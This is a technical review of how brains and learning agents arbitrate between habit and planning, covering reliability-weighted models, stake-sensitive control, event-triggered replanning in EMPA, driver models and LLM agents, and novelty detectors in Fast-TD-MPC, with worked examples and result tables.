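Here *x* is the reliability of the habit learner, *A* sets how large the rate can be, and *B* sets how steeply it falls. β has the same form, with the planner's reliability in place of *x*.

Suppose α is 0.3, β is 0.1 and *P* starts at 0.5. In the first trial, *P* gains 0.3 × 0.5 and loses 0.1 × 0.5, so it rises to 0.6. In the second, it gains 0.12 and loses 0.06, so it rises to 0.66. It settles where the gains equal the losses, at α / (α + β), or 0.75, and each trial closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap. If *A* is 1 and *B* is 3 for both rates, these values of α and β correspond to a reliability of about 0.28 for the habit learner and 0.73 for the planner. Suppose the world then becomes less predictable and the planner's reliability also falls to 0.28. β rises to 0.3, and *P* drops from 0.75 to 0.6, then to 0.54, approaching 0.5.

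The agent averages the planner's and the habit learner's values, giving the planner's values weight *P*. If the planner values left at 0.8 and right at 0.4, while the habit learner values left at 0.3 and right at 0.7, both options are worth 0.55 when *P* is 0.5. When *P* is 0.75, left is worth 0.675 and right 0.475. The same weight applies to every action, whereas Daw and colleagues' agent compares the controllers separately for each action. According to Kool and colleagues, the 2014 model also contains a fixed bias towards habit, which represents the extra effort of planning.

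### Coins, rooms and the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex

Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator* describes the game that Lee and colleagues used, which had players move through on-screen rooms that held red, yellow and blue coins. Players learned the layout in a practice period. In each round of the real game, they chose left or right twice and collected the coins in the room where they ended up. The researchers announced beforehand which coins the players could exchange for money. When only one colour counted, players had to work out which room to aim for. When every colour counted, they could repeat the choices that had paid before. The researchers also changed the probabilities of moving between rooms, which changed how well a planner could predict the next room.

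Lee and colleagues found that the arbitration model matched the choices and the brain scans better than the other models they tested. They identified two areas at the front of the brain that seem to do the arbitrating, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex. The relationship between activity in these areas and activity in the posterior putamen, which is associated with habit, changed according to which controller was more reliable. They found no such change for areas associated with planning, so the arbitrator may work mainly by increasing or reducing the influence of habit. O'Doherty suggested, as a possibility for future work to test, that habit might be the default state, which the arbitrator restrains when planning is more reliable.

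Kim and colleagues recruited 24 adults and scanned 22 of them. Players made two choices in a row to win a silver, red or blue token, and the researchers drew a new value for each colour, from 1 to 10, before every trial. In some short blocks of trials, an action led to its usual next state 90 per cent of the time, and in others it led to either of two states with equal probability. The second choice also varied by block, with either two or four options. Players had 100 practice trials and then about 400 trials in the scanner, and the researchers did not tell them the probabilities.

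Kim and colleagues measured planning by how closely each choice matched that of an ideal agent that knew the true structure of the game. They simulated habitual and planning learners, and the planners scored higher on this measure in all four conditions. The players' scores varied strongly with how predictable the transitions were, and this effect depended on the number of options.

Random transitions should lower the planner's reliability, and in the fitted model they did shift control towards habit. But a low reliability score can mean either that the planner's model of the world is wrong or that the model is right and the world is random. A planner that knows the transition probabilities exactly has an average state prediction error of 0.18 with the 90 per cent transitions, but an error of 0.5 on every trial with the 50 per cent transitions, however much it learns. This ambiguity does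 little harm in this game, because when transitions are random a player's first choice hardly affects where they end up, so there is little to plan. The score would be misleading in a card game, where each draw is hard to predict but working out the odds is still worthwhile.

### What task complexity changed

Kim and colleagues expected that four options would overwhelm the planner and push people towards habit. They combined 13 ways in which complexity might affect the two rates, including no effect, with three ways in which it might affect the randomness of choices and three designs for the habit learner. They fitted the resulting 117 models to each player's choices. The best model had an exceedance probability above 0.99, and 0.97 when they compared only the best five. Exceedance probability is the probability that a model describes more people than any other model in the comparison.

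In the winning model, complexity had the opposite of the expected effect. Having four options instead of two doubled α and left β unchanged. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.1, this raises the settled weight on planning from 0.75 to 0.86. People also explored more when they had more options. The model's habit learner kept a separate set of cached values for each token colour that might be the most valuable, so it could respond to a familiar change of goal by switching sets.

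Kim and colleagues also report that when transitions were random and there were four options, people gave up planning and relied on habit. The evidence for this is weaker, because in the fitted weights the interaction between predictability and complexity had a *p*-value of 0.039, while their separate effects both had *p*-values below 0.0001. Doubling α by itself also raises the weight on planning, with the settled weight going from 0.5 to 0.67 when β is 0.3. Any fall would have to come through the reliabilities, for instance if the planner predicted worse when there were more options. As Kim and colleagues note, the weights come from a model fitted to people's choices, not from direct observation of how they decided.

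They also acknowledge that having four options gives the habit learner less practice with each one, so its cached values are less accurate. People may have planned more because habit was less useful, rather than in response to the task's difficulty.

The brain scans replicated the main result of 2014. Activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex on both sides tracked the reliability of each controller, and tracked the higher of the two scores most closely. This is a slightly odd signal for an arbitrator, because the higher score alone doesn't show which controller it belongs to. Complexity did not change the region's activity directly, but the reliability signal was weaker when there were four options. The model with complexity explained the scans better than the 2014 model in most of this region and in most of the area that combines the two sets of values.

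*Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* reports choices from 63 people, 28 of whom were scanned. Like earlier studies, it found state prediction errors in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and insula and reward prediction errors in the ventral striatum. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* studied people who had to weigh other people's advice against their own experience. Activity related to that choice overlapped with the right prefrontal region that Lee and colleagues had identified, which suggests that the region's role is not limited to habit and planning. In *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, people chose between learning from their own outcomes and learning by watching others. They tended to favour whichever was more reliable, but the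 strength of this tendency varied considerably between people.

### Does the region cause the switch?

Brain scans can show that activity in a region rises and falls with reliability, but to test whether the region sets the weight given to habit and planning, researchers have to interfere with that region and see whether behaviour changes.

In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) used magnetic pulses through the skull to disrupt the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which neighbours the region that Lee and colleagues identified. Disrupting the right side made people rely more on habit, while disrupting the left side impaired planning only in people with low working memory capacity. The experiment shows that planning depends on this area, but it is weak evidence about arbitration. Kim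 and colleagues found the planner's own prediction errors in the same area, so the pulses may have impaired the planner and left the arbitrator intact.

Lesion studies have the same ambiguity. In *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, monkeys chose either by picture or by movement. Monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum leaned towards choosing by movement and responded faster. Their bias towards movement may reflect a preference for the easier strategy rather than impaired arbitration.

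Gilger, Hellrung and colleagues (2023) report in *Arbitration between model-free and model-based control is not affected by transient changes* that short-lived changes in serotonin levels had no effect on the balance between habit and planning. That result doesn't test the prefrontal region, because serotonin acts throughout the brain. The behavioural evidence that people weigh habit and planning by their reliability is therefore much better than the evidence for where in the brain they do it.

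### People plan more when more is at stake

The strongest objection to the model comes from an experiment in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (Kool, Gershman and Cushman, 2017), in which people planned more when the stakes were higher. Reliability measures how well a controller predicts, but an agent also has reason to care how much reward a good decision would bring. The experiment needs two games, one in which planning increases the reward and one in which it doesn't.

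In the older game, as Kool and colleagues describe it, the player chooses one of two spaceships. Each flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet 30 per cent. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, each of which gives treasure with a probability that drifts slowly between 0.25 and 0.75. Habit and planning lead to different choices when a ship lands on its less usual planet and the player finds treasure there. A habit learner chooses the same ship again, but a planner chooses the other ship because it usually flies to that planet.

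Players who plan more do not reliably earn more in this game. Kool and colleagues simulated 1,000 players, ranging from pure habit to pure planning, and found no systematic link between planning and reward. Among 197 real players, the correlation was 0.10, which was not statistically significant. The choice of ship has little influence on the reward, and because each outcome is either treasure or nothing, planners get a poor estimate of an alien's current chances of giving treasure.

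In the newer game, each round starts at one of two places, picked at random, and both offer ships to the same two planets. Each ship always reaches its planet, and each planet gives a number of points that drifts over time. A planner that finds a good planet from one starting place will fly there from the other as well, whereas a habit learner has to discover it separately from each place. Players who planned more did earn more in this game, with a correlation of 0.55 between planning and reward among 184 players.

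Kool, Gershman and Cushman then added a cue to both games that showed the stakes at the start of each round, with the stakes in random order. High stakes increased planning only in the newer game. This rules out a simple reflex of trying harder whenever there is more money, because the money was just as visible in the older game.

A weight based on reliability can't produce this result. The cue doesn't alter either controller's record of predictions, so α, β and *P* are the same whether the stakes are high or low. Larger rewards might cause larger reward prediction errors afterwards, which would lower the habit learner's reliability. But that would increase planning in the following rounds, whatever their stakes, whereas the players planned more in the high-stakes rounds themselves.

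One possible fix is to multiply α by the stakes, as Kim and colleagues multiplied it by complexity. Higher stakes would then increase planning in both games, but results from the older game ruled out such an automatic response. To tell the games apart, an agent needs some record of how much reward planning has brought in each. Kool and colleagues propose that the brain stores an average reward for each controller in each task, subtracts a penalty from the planner's average, and compares the two. They allow that a drive for reliable predictions might also play a role. Kim and colleagues' later model still has no term for stakes, so the objection still applies.

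### The planner keeps running

Kim and colleagues assume in their model that the planner computes values throughout the game, even when its weight is small, because players never relied entirely on habit. They expect that in everyday life the planner would eventually shut down, because relying on habit would otherwise save no computation. Their game changed every few trials to produce plenty of switching for the scanner to detect, and they think switches in everyday life are slower.

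This scheme could save the effort of planning more easily than Daw and colleagues' could, because the agent can update the planner's reliability without searching ahead. It only has to look up the stored probability of the state it has just reached. An agent could therefore stop planning whenever *P* fell below some threshold and keep scoring the planner in the meantime. *P* would then act as a trigger. Neither imaging study tested such an agent.

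Some designers of artificial agents have taken up the model. In *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning*, Lee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) argue that most learning programs resemble the habit learner and need a lot of new experience when the goal changes, while people can switch strategy after a few observations. They call the brain's control over its own learning strategies meta-control. They concede that planning programs don't always need less data than habit-like ones.

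Kim and Lee built meta-control into an agent called Meta-Dyna, which extends Dyna, an older design that learns from both real and simulated experience. Meta-Dyna trains one network on real experience and another on sequences generated by its model of the world. It computes the two reliabilities, sets *P* with the equation above, and blends the networks' outputs. Kim and Lee tested it in a two-stage game like the ones in the scanner, in a grid world with random transitions, and in a version of the video game Pong with several goals. It had a higher average reward, scored higher on choice optimality and needed fewer trials to succeed than the standard learning programs they compared it with.

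These results show that weighing two learners by reliability can help a program adapt when goals and transitions change, the situation Kim and Lee designed it for. They don't show that it saves computation, because the program in the published algorithm generates the same number of simulated experiences in every episode, whether *P* is high or low.

### A score for the controller, not for the situation

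Each controller has a single reliability, averaged over the states the agent has recently visited, and the agent uses the same value when it enters a new state. Suppose that habit has predicted well for a long time in familiar rooms, so that α is 0.1, β is 0.3 and *P* has settled at 0.25. When the agent enters a new room, it has no useful cached values for anything there, but the habit learner still gets three quarters of the control over the agent's first choice.

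Daw and colleagues' agent would do better at this point because it tracks uncertainty separately for each action, and the variance for an action it has never tried is large. A running average of prediction errors takes less computation because it leaves out where the errors occurred, but without that information the agent can't tell that its record doesn't apply.

The players in these experiments never faced this problem in full. Kim and colleagues gave them 100 practice trials to explore the states before the scored trials began. The researchers then changed the probability of moving between states, the number of options and the value of the tokens.

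Even after the first surprise in the new room, the score responds slowly. In the earlier example, an error of 0.9 raised the habit learner's average error from 0.2 to only 0.27. It takes six errors of that size in a row to bring the average above 0.5. This slow response is useful when single errors are mostly due to chance, because the agent doesn't abandon a good habit after one unlucky outcome. It is a problem when the first error means that the plan has failed.

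## Replanning when a prediction fails

An agent in the middle of a plan can learn more from a single error than a running average would show, because the plan contains a prediction for that particular step. To choose a sequence of actions, a planner that searches a model of the world has to simulate the state that would follow each one. The agent can store those states with the actions and then follow a loop:

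1. Plan, and store the actions and the predicted states.
2. Take the next action.
3. Compare the new state with the stored prediction.
4. If they are close enough, go back to step 2. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

Suppose the planner examines 1,000 simulated states to find a plan of ten actions. An agent that replans before every action examines 10,000 states. If everything goes as predicted, an agent that replans only when a prediction fails examines 1,000 states and compares the predicted state with the observed one ten times. Its designer still has to decide which differences should trigger replanning and how large they have to be.

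### Event-triggered control

Control engineers worked out a formal version of this loop for machines such as motors and aircraft. A digital controller measures the state of the machine, computes a correction and holds that correction until it computes the next one. Traditionally it recomputes at fixed intervals, which have to be short enough for the worst case. Paulo Tabuada's *Event-Triggered Real-Time Scheduling of Stabilizing Control Tasks* (2007) replaces the clock with a condition on an error. In the simplest case, the controller recomputes when:

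|*e*| ≥ σ × |*x*|

Here *x* is the current state, measured as a distance from the target, and *e* is the difference between that state and the state at the last computation. The designer chooses the constant σ. The controller stores no plan, but it holds its correction as if the state had not changed. The error in that assumption is *e*.

Suppose that, without control, the state moves away from the target at a speed equal to its distance from it, and that the controller pushes back at twice the distance it last measured. With σ set at 0.25, a state that starts at 1 falls to 0.8 after about 0.18 units of time. The error, which is the gap between the last measured state and the current one, is then 0.2, a quarter of 0.8, so the controller recomputes. It next recomputes at 0.64, when the error is 0.16. The allowed error shrinks as the state approaches the target.

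The condition guarantees that the state converges to the target. In the example, *x*² / 2 changes at a rate of −*x*² − 2*xe*. As long as |*e*| is no more than a quarter of |*x*|, the second term adds at most *x*² / 2, so the total rate is at most −*x*² / 2 and the state keeps shrinking. Tabuada proved a general version for systems with more complicated equations. He also proved that there is a minimum time between computations, so the trigger cannot cause infinitely many of them in a finite time.

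These proofs make the strong assumptions that the controller measures the whole state continuously, the equations describe the machine correctly and vary smoothly, and nothing outside disturbs the machine. They also require the correction to be robust enough that small measurement errors cause only small deviations. Disturbances are a particular problem near the target, where the threshold is close to zero and a slight nudge can trigger a new computation.

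Agents that learn their model of the world use the same loop, but without the guarantee, because they meet few of these assumptions. Their model may be wrong, they may see only part of the state, and their planner may fail to find a good plan.

### Choosing which errors count

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a program that learns simple video games by working out their rules. Its planner returns a list of actions and the state it predicts after each one. Many of the games contain creatures that move at random, so an agent that replanned after every wrong prediction would replan almost constantly.

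EMPA therefore ignores most prediction errors. After each action, it replans only if its own position differs from the prediction or if it is too close to a dangerous object that is not where the plan predicted. Tsividis and colleagues defined "too close" as within three squares, and they report that a larger distance would also work but would make the agent replan more often.

A designer chose these two conditions, which suit games where the main risk is touching something deadly. They miss errors that make a plan pointless but not dangerous. In one of the games, for example, the player has to catch butterflies that move at random. If a butterfly leaves its predicted square, neither condition holds, so the agent finishes its current plan before looking for another.

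EMPA plans further ahead when the game is stable and predictable, examining up to 1,000 imagined states at first and doubling the limit after repeated failures. When things change quickly, it looks for shorter plans that make partial progress. If neither search finds a satisfactory plan, it examines up to 50 states for a short plan that avoids losing. At the start of a new game, it waits 15 steps and observes how objects move, because a plan made without a reliable model would almost always fail immediately.

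Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. They scored players' efficiency by how many levels they completed and how few steps they took. EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 games. DDQN, a standard learning program that does not plan, was less than a hundredth as efficient as people on 67 games.

These results support EMPA as a whole but provide little evidence about its trigger. Tsividis and colleagues tested versions without parts of the exploration and planning methods, but every version kept the same replanning rule. Replanning also took no game time because the game waited for the program's next move, whereas the physical world doesn't pause while an agent replans.

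### Slow drift

A threshold on individual prediction errors can miss a plan that fails gradually. Suppose a robot is driving down a corridor, and a worn wheel pushes it 0.3 metres to the left at every step. The robot replans only when its prediction error exceeds 1 metre. If it predicts each step from its current position, the error is always 0.3 metres, so it never replans, even as it approaches the wall.

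The robot can detect the drift by comparing its position with the one in its original plan, or by adding up the errors in its fresh predictions. Either way, it replans after the fourth step. The two methods give different results if a loose steering joint pushes the robot 0.3 metres alternately left and right, as the table shows.

| Step | Steady drift: latest error | Steady drift: sum of errors | Steady drift: distance from plan | Alternating pushes: sum of errors | Alternating pushes: distance from plan |
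|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

If a robot is pushed alternately in opposite directions and adds up the sizes of its errors, it replans after the fourth step even though it is exactly on course. Comparing its position with the original plan avoids this false alarm but requires a fixed plan that reaches far enough ahead. A driver in traffic doesn't have a fixed plan, because the driver constantly extends and adjusts the plan.

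### A driver who accumulates surprise

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, use accumulated surprise to explain how long people take to react to danger on the road. At each moment, their simulated driver observes the other car, predicts a range of paths it might take, and scores its own current plan against them. A bad score counts as surprise, which the driver adds to a running total.

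The driver keeps its plan and extends it by one step while the total is below a threshold, and searches for a completely new plan once the total reaches it. Schumann and colleagues express the rate of accumulation as a fraction of the threshold, which amounts to setting the threshold at 1. If the surprise is 0.3 at every step, the total is 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.2, so the driver replans on the fourth step. A rule that compared each step's surprise with 1 would never trigger replanning here. If the surprise is 0.6 at every step, the driver replans on the second step, so it reacts faster to a more urgent danger.

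Schumann and colleagues use "surprise" in an unusual sense, calculating it from how undesirable the current plan's expected outcome is. Their model follows active inference, a theory in which an agent expects the observations it prefers and acts to bring them about. The driver wants to keep its speed, stay in its lane, avoid harsh braking and steering, keep a safe distance and avoid collisions. A collision therefore causes high surprise even if the driver is certain it will happen, while a strange billboard, however improbable, causes none if it affects none of these goals.

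This definition removes the need for a separate rule about which errors matter, such as EMPA's. The designer still has to specify what the driver wants and how much each aim counts. The signal also takes more computation than EMPA's comparison, because the driver has to imagine the other car's possible paths and score its own plan at every step, so the trigger saves only the search for alternative plans.

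In one simulation, the driver is travelling at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds behind another car, when that car brakes. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking and another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to replan. It then chooses to brake and takes 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the pedal, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to fit human data on two kinds of emergency, a car ahead braking and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. Without adjusting it further, they then tested it on a third, in which a car turns into the driver's lane at an intersection without giving way. The model's typical reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. This is good evidence that the model generalises, although the test covered only two versions of one situation, with 26 people's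 responses to each.

Schumann and colleagues also removed evidence accumulation, so the simulated driver replanned at every step and reacted much faster than people do. In the more difficult version of the intersection scenario, it avoided every collision, while people and the full model often crashed. But it usually crashed when an oncoming car moved only partly into its lane, because it braked to a stop before it was clear which way to steer, and a stationary car cannot move sideways. Waiting for more evidence can therefore prevent a premature reaction, but it can also use up time the driver needs. They set out to reproduce human behaviour, so their results don't show which threshold would be safest.

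High surprise doesn't mean that replanning will help. In one simulation, an oncoming car headed straight for the simulated driver, which replanned four times in 1.4 seconds and still crashed. The driver could not tell where the other car would go and expected it to return to its own lane, so it found no clearly better plan until it was too late. When Schumann and colleagues kept the same trigger but let the driver consider ten times as many plans at each replanning, its collision rate in this situation fell from 82.3 to 51.6 per cent.

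### Replanning when a partner changes task

An agent that works with others can also replan when a partner does something unexpected. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) presents such an agent for a cooking game in which two players prepare burritos together. A language model chooses the agent's next task from a list of 27, such as washing a plate or fetching rice, and a simple program carries it out step by step. The agent cannot talk to its partner, so it has to infer the partner's task from the partner's movements.

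The agent estimates how likely someone doing each possible task would be to make the partner's observed movements, and uses these probabilities to update its belief about the partner's task. Before each update, it checks whether its current best guess explains the recent movements. It multiplies the probabilities of the movements from at most the last ten steps, assuming the partner is doing that task, and treats a product below 0.04 as a contradiction. For example, if the agent thinks its partner is washing plates, and the partner makes two movements with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 for a plate-washer, the product is 0.03 and the agent registers a contradiction.

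The agent makes this check before updating its belief because the updated belief might already have shifted to a task that explains the movements, which would hide the contradiction. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding up Shannon surprise, so this is another accumulating trigger, with a threshold of about 4.6 bits. It can fire without any real change. For example, ten movements with probability 0.7 each give a product of 0.028, although each was more likely than not.

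A contradiction interrupts the agent's current task only if four other conditions hold:

- The agent's best guess about its partner has stayed the same for three updates.
- The agent gives that guess a probability of at least 0.65.
- The agent is in the middle of a task.
- At least six steps have passed since the last interruption.

When all these conditions hold, the language model receives the updated belief and chooses a new task.

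Goel and colleagues compared the contradiction trigger with three others: replanning every ten steps, replanning whenever the partner finished a task or picked up a relevant item, and replanning whenever a separate language model recommended it. In one setting, an open kitchen with partners that differed in how much they liked plating food and washing dishes, the contradiction trigger led to 2.0 replans per episode and a reward of 1,533. The other triggers led to similar rewards with many more replans. The fixed schedule led to 43 replans and a reward of 1,490, the language model's recommendations to 119 and 1,480, and the partner's actions to 169 and 1,510.

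That was one of nine settings, which combined three kitchens with three groups of partners. For six of them, the table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the number of replans per episode. In the other three, a divided kitchen kept every agent's reward below 20, so the triggers can't be usefully compared.

| Kitchen and partners' preferences | Contradiction | Every ten steps | Partner's visible events | Language-model judge |
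|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 1,533 (2.0) | 1,490 (43.0) | 1,510 (169.0) | 1,480 (119.0) |
| Open, chopping and cooking rice | 337 (1.8) | 515 (15.0) | 304 (50.4) | 403 (34.0) |
| Open, fetching ingredients | 1,420 (3.0) | 1,395 (51.0) | 1,370 (115.0) | 1,400 (98.0) |
| Ring, plating and washing | 663 (1.6) | 695 (66.9) | 629 (107.1) | 721 (97.1) |
| Ring, chopping and cooking rice | 231 (7.5) | 218 (76.3) | 202 (87.5) | 201 (110.6) |
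| Ring, fetching ingredients | 506 (9.3) | 416 (52.8) | 455 (110.9) | 558 (103.3) |

The contradiction trigger earned the most reward in three of the six settings and always replanned far less. However, in the open kitchen with partners that differed over chopping and cooking rice, the fixed schedule earned about 50% more. Rewards varied so widely between episodes that most of the differences could be due to chance.

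The counts also make the saving look larger than it was. The agent calls the language model when it finishes a task as well as when it interrupts one, but the count of 2.0 seems to include only the interruptions. The count of 43 is puzzling too, because replanning every ten steps in a 2,400-step episode should give 240 replans.

A better test of the trigger is whether it improves on the belief it depends on. Goel and colleagues gave the language model the same belief about the partner but did not let a contradiction interrupt a task. The average reward fell from 1,533 to 1,190 in the open kitchen with the plating and washing partners, and it also fell in seven of the other eight settings, though often only slightly. ProAgent, a rival agent without the trigger, guessed the partner's task about as well in the open kitchen (78 per cent compared with 79). But when its guess was right, it still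 chose or continued an unsuitable task 41 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the agent with the trigger.

The partners were programs with fixed preferences. Goel and colleagues leave it to future work to test with human partners who change strategy during an episode.

### When a trigger deserves a planner call

In all these designs, the agent replans as soon as the trigger's conditions hold. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, argue that this is a mistake when the planner is a large language model. Their controller, BRACE, receives the triggers and decides whether each one warrants a call to the planner.

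Their main reason is that planning takes time while the world keeps changing. A robot's request to a language model usually includes the task, its recent history and a record of what went wrong, so the request grows as the robot works. It grows faster when several robots share messages. In one navigation test, a planning call took 2.3 seconds with one agent and 29.7 seconds with eight. A slow call delays the robot's next action, and the delay can trigger another slow call.

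A robot that replans too often may also abandon each new plan before trying it. The success rate can hide these problems. In a simulated navigation task, a robot succeeded every time, even though 85.5 per cent of its planning calls exceeded the 2.5-second limit.

BRACE accepts triggers of three kinds: a regular schedule, a failure such as a repeated error or a departure from the expected path, and a hazard such as another robot coming too close. It normally allows a planning call only when all of the following are true:

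- A trigger has fired.
- At least δ steps have passed since the last planning call.
- At least ω steps have passed since the plan last changed.

If δ is 3 and the robot replans at step 10, BRACE ignores triggers at steps 11 and 12 and can allow one at step 13. After repeated failures, it can relax these limits. When it allows a call, it also sets a time limit and a maximum length for the request. A separate method, E-RECAP, shortens the request by removing the parts it predicts matter least.

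Liu and colleagues tested the combination on a robot arm that had to pick up fruit or push a T-shaped block into place. They gave each method 25 attempts at each task.

| Task | Method | Successes out of 25 | Replans per attempt | Calls over the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up fruit | Plan once | 2 | 0 | – |
| Pick up fruit | Replan without BRACE | 6 | 3.4 | 42.7% |
| Pick up fruit | BRACE with shorter requests | 10 | 1.9 | 18.6% |
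| Push block | Plan once | 0 | 0 | – |
| Push block | Replan without BRACE | 3 | 3.8 | 61.3% |
| Push block | BRACE with shorter requests | 8 | 2.2 | 27.5% |

BRACE produced more successes with fewer replans on both tasks. The numbers are small, and the robot tests don't separate the effect of holding back triggers from the effect of shortening requests.

The simulations tested BRACE and shorter requests separately, with mixed results. In the navigation task, BRACE alone barely changed the share of late calls (from 85.5 to 85.3 per cent), while shorter requests alone reduced it to 3.6 per cent. In a task in which robots passed a shoe to each other, shorter requests alone left every call late, while BRACE alone halved the share of late calls and cut the robots' waiting time from 9.1 to 4.2 seconds.

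Replanning less does not always lead to success. In a harder version of the shoe task, robots that planned once, or replanned without BRACE, always failed. With BRACE and shorter requests, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time but replanned more often, 36.8 times per episode compared with 30.4.

Liu and colleagues also varied the waiting periods δ and ω in a simplified simulation, where a robot without BRACE called the planner 167 times per episode and succeeded 5 per cent of the time. BRACE worked best with both set to zero, succeeding 98.3 per cent of the time with about 14 calls. Raising δ to 3 reduced success to 81.7 per cent, and raising ω to 2 reduced it to 75 per cent. Success depended more on how quickly BRACE detected that the robot was stuck. With no waiting periods, success fell to 25 per cent when BRACE collected evidence over three steps instead of one. These results support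 having a controller between the trigger and the planner, but give little support for making it wait a fixed time.

### The error comes after the action

An agent detects a prediction error only after something has gone wrong. This may be acceptable in a video game, where EMPA learns that an object is deadly by touching it and then restarts the level. The robot arm could often recover too, since a fruit that slips from its grip may still be within reach.

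On the road, the delay can determine whether a driver avoids a crash. The simulated driver's car travelled 21 metres in the 1.4 seconds before the driver began to brake. The driver's surprise came from an imagined collision, so it could react before the crash, but only after the other car had begun to brake.

Lowering the threshold shortens the delay between the prediction error and the new plan, but the error still cannot occur before the first action. To prevent a harmful first action, the agent needs a detector that checks the situation before the fast policy acts.

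## Detectors of unfamiliar input that switch a fast policy to a planner

Before the agent acts, a detector of unfamiliar input measures how far the current situation is from those in a collection of earlier experience. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) presents Fast-TD-MPC, which uses a fast policy in familiar states and a planner in unfamiliar ones.

### Copying a planner into a fast policy

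Fast-TD-MPC builds on an existing program, TD-MPC2, which learns a model of its world and plans afresh for every action:

1. It converts the state of the robot into a list of 512 numbers.
2. It proposes 512 sequences of three actions. A learned policy supplies 24 of them, and the rest are random variations on the current best guess.
3. It uses its model to predict the reward from each sequence, and adds the estimated value of the state where the sequence ends.
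4. It moves its best guess towards the 64 sequences with the highest totals. It then returns to step 2, for six rounds in all.
5. It takes the first action of the resulting sequence and starts again.

The program simulates about 9,200 steps for each action it takes. On a fast graphics processor, this takes about 26 milliseconds.

To get a fast policy, Goh and colleagues recorded 500 episodes of the planner for each trained copy of TD-MPC2. They then trained a small network to reproduce the planner's action from the same 512 numbers, a technique called distillation. The network chooses an action in about 0.4 milliseconds, which saves far more time than using a smaller planner. When they cut the planner from 512 proposals to 64, it was hardly any faster, because most of the time is fixed overhead from using the processor, and it earned 22 per cent less reward on one large group of tasks.

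The fast policy learned only from states the planner visited, so a small mistake can take it into a state where it has no example to follow. Its next action there is likely to be worse.

### Distance and threshold

To build the detector, Goh and colleagues ran the fast policy by itself for 400 episodes and collected every state it visited. They score a new state *z* by the square of its Mahalanobis distance from this collection. This distance takes into account how much the collected states vary in each direction:

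*g*(*z*) = (*z* − *m*)ᵀ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ (*z* − *m*)

Here *m* is the average of the collected states, and Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each of the 512 numbers varies and how strongly each pair varies together. *I* is the identity matrix, λ is 0.01, and ᵀ turns the list of differences into a row so that the product is a single number. If the 512 numbers varied independently, the formula would divide each squared difference from the average by that number's variance plus 0.01 and add up the results.

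Suppose a state consisted of only two such numbers, both with an average of 0 and with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The state (1, 0) would score 0.99 and (0, 1) would score 50. Both are one unit from the average, but the collected states often differ from it that much in the first number and almost never in the second. Without λ, the second score would be 100, and it would grow without limit as the second number's variance shrank.

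Goh and colleagues then ran the fast policy for another 100 episodes, scored the states and set the threshold at a percentile of the scores. With the 90th percentile, one state in ten from those episodes scores above the threshold. The same rule gives each task its own threshold.

With the threshold at the 90th percentile, the program planned on 13 to 60 per cent of steps, depending on the group of tasks, rather than the expected 10 per cent. This is probably because the threshold was set using episodes in which the fast policy acted alone. Once the planner takes over, it leads the robot into states that the fast policy would not have reached, and these also score as unfamiliar.

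The average time per step follows from ρ, the share of steps on which the program plans:

time per step ≈ encoder + detector + ρ × planner + (1 − ρ) × fast policy + simulator

The encoder is the network that turns the state into 512 numbers, and the simulator is the program that stands in for the physical world. ρ was 0.33 for the three groups of tasks that Goh and colleagues ran on their fastest processor with the threshold at the 90th percentile. The formula gives 0.35 + 0.17 + 0.33 × 26.3 + 0.67 × 0.38 + 1.4, or about 10.9 milliseconds, which matches the measured average. Planning at every step took 27.9 milliseconds.

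The detector takes only 0.17 milliseconds, so it reduces the average time per step if it avoids at least one planner call in 150. But a step on which the program plans still takes about 27 milliseconds, so a robot that has to move every 10 milliseconds would be late on each of those steps.

### Results on 103 tasks

Goh and colleagues tested the program on 103 simulated tasks from four collections. Most of the DMControl tasks involve bodies that balance, walk or run. In Meta-World and ManiSkill2, a robot arm handles objects, and in MyoSuite, simulated muscles move a hand. The table shows the average reward for DMControl, where the maximum is 1,000, and the success rate for the other collections, with milliseconds per step in brackets.

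| Collection | Planner at every step | Fast policy only | Threshold at 50th percentile | Threshold at 90th percentile | Threshold at 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl (39 tasks) | 820 (27.3) | 623 (1.6) | 829 (19.4) | 785 (6.5) | 650 (1.9) |
| Meta-World (50 tasks) | 84% (26.9) | 87% (2.5) | 85% (24.8) | 85% (12.2) | 85% (6.2) |
| MyoSuite (10 tasks) | 40% (35.5) | 35% (3.6) | 39% (31.4) | 37% (22.6) | 28% (10.9) |
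| ManiSkill2 (4 tasks) | 65% (45.9) | 19% (10.7) | 54% (33.9) | 32% (16.0) | 20% (11.5) |

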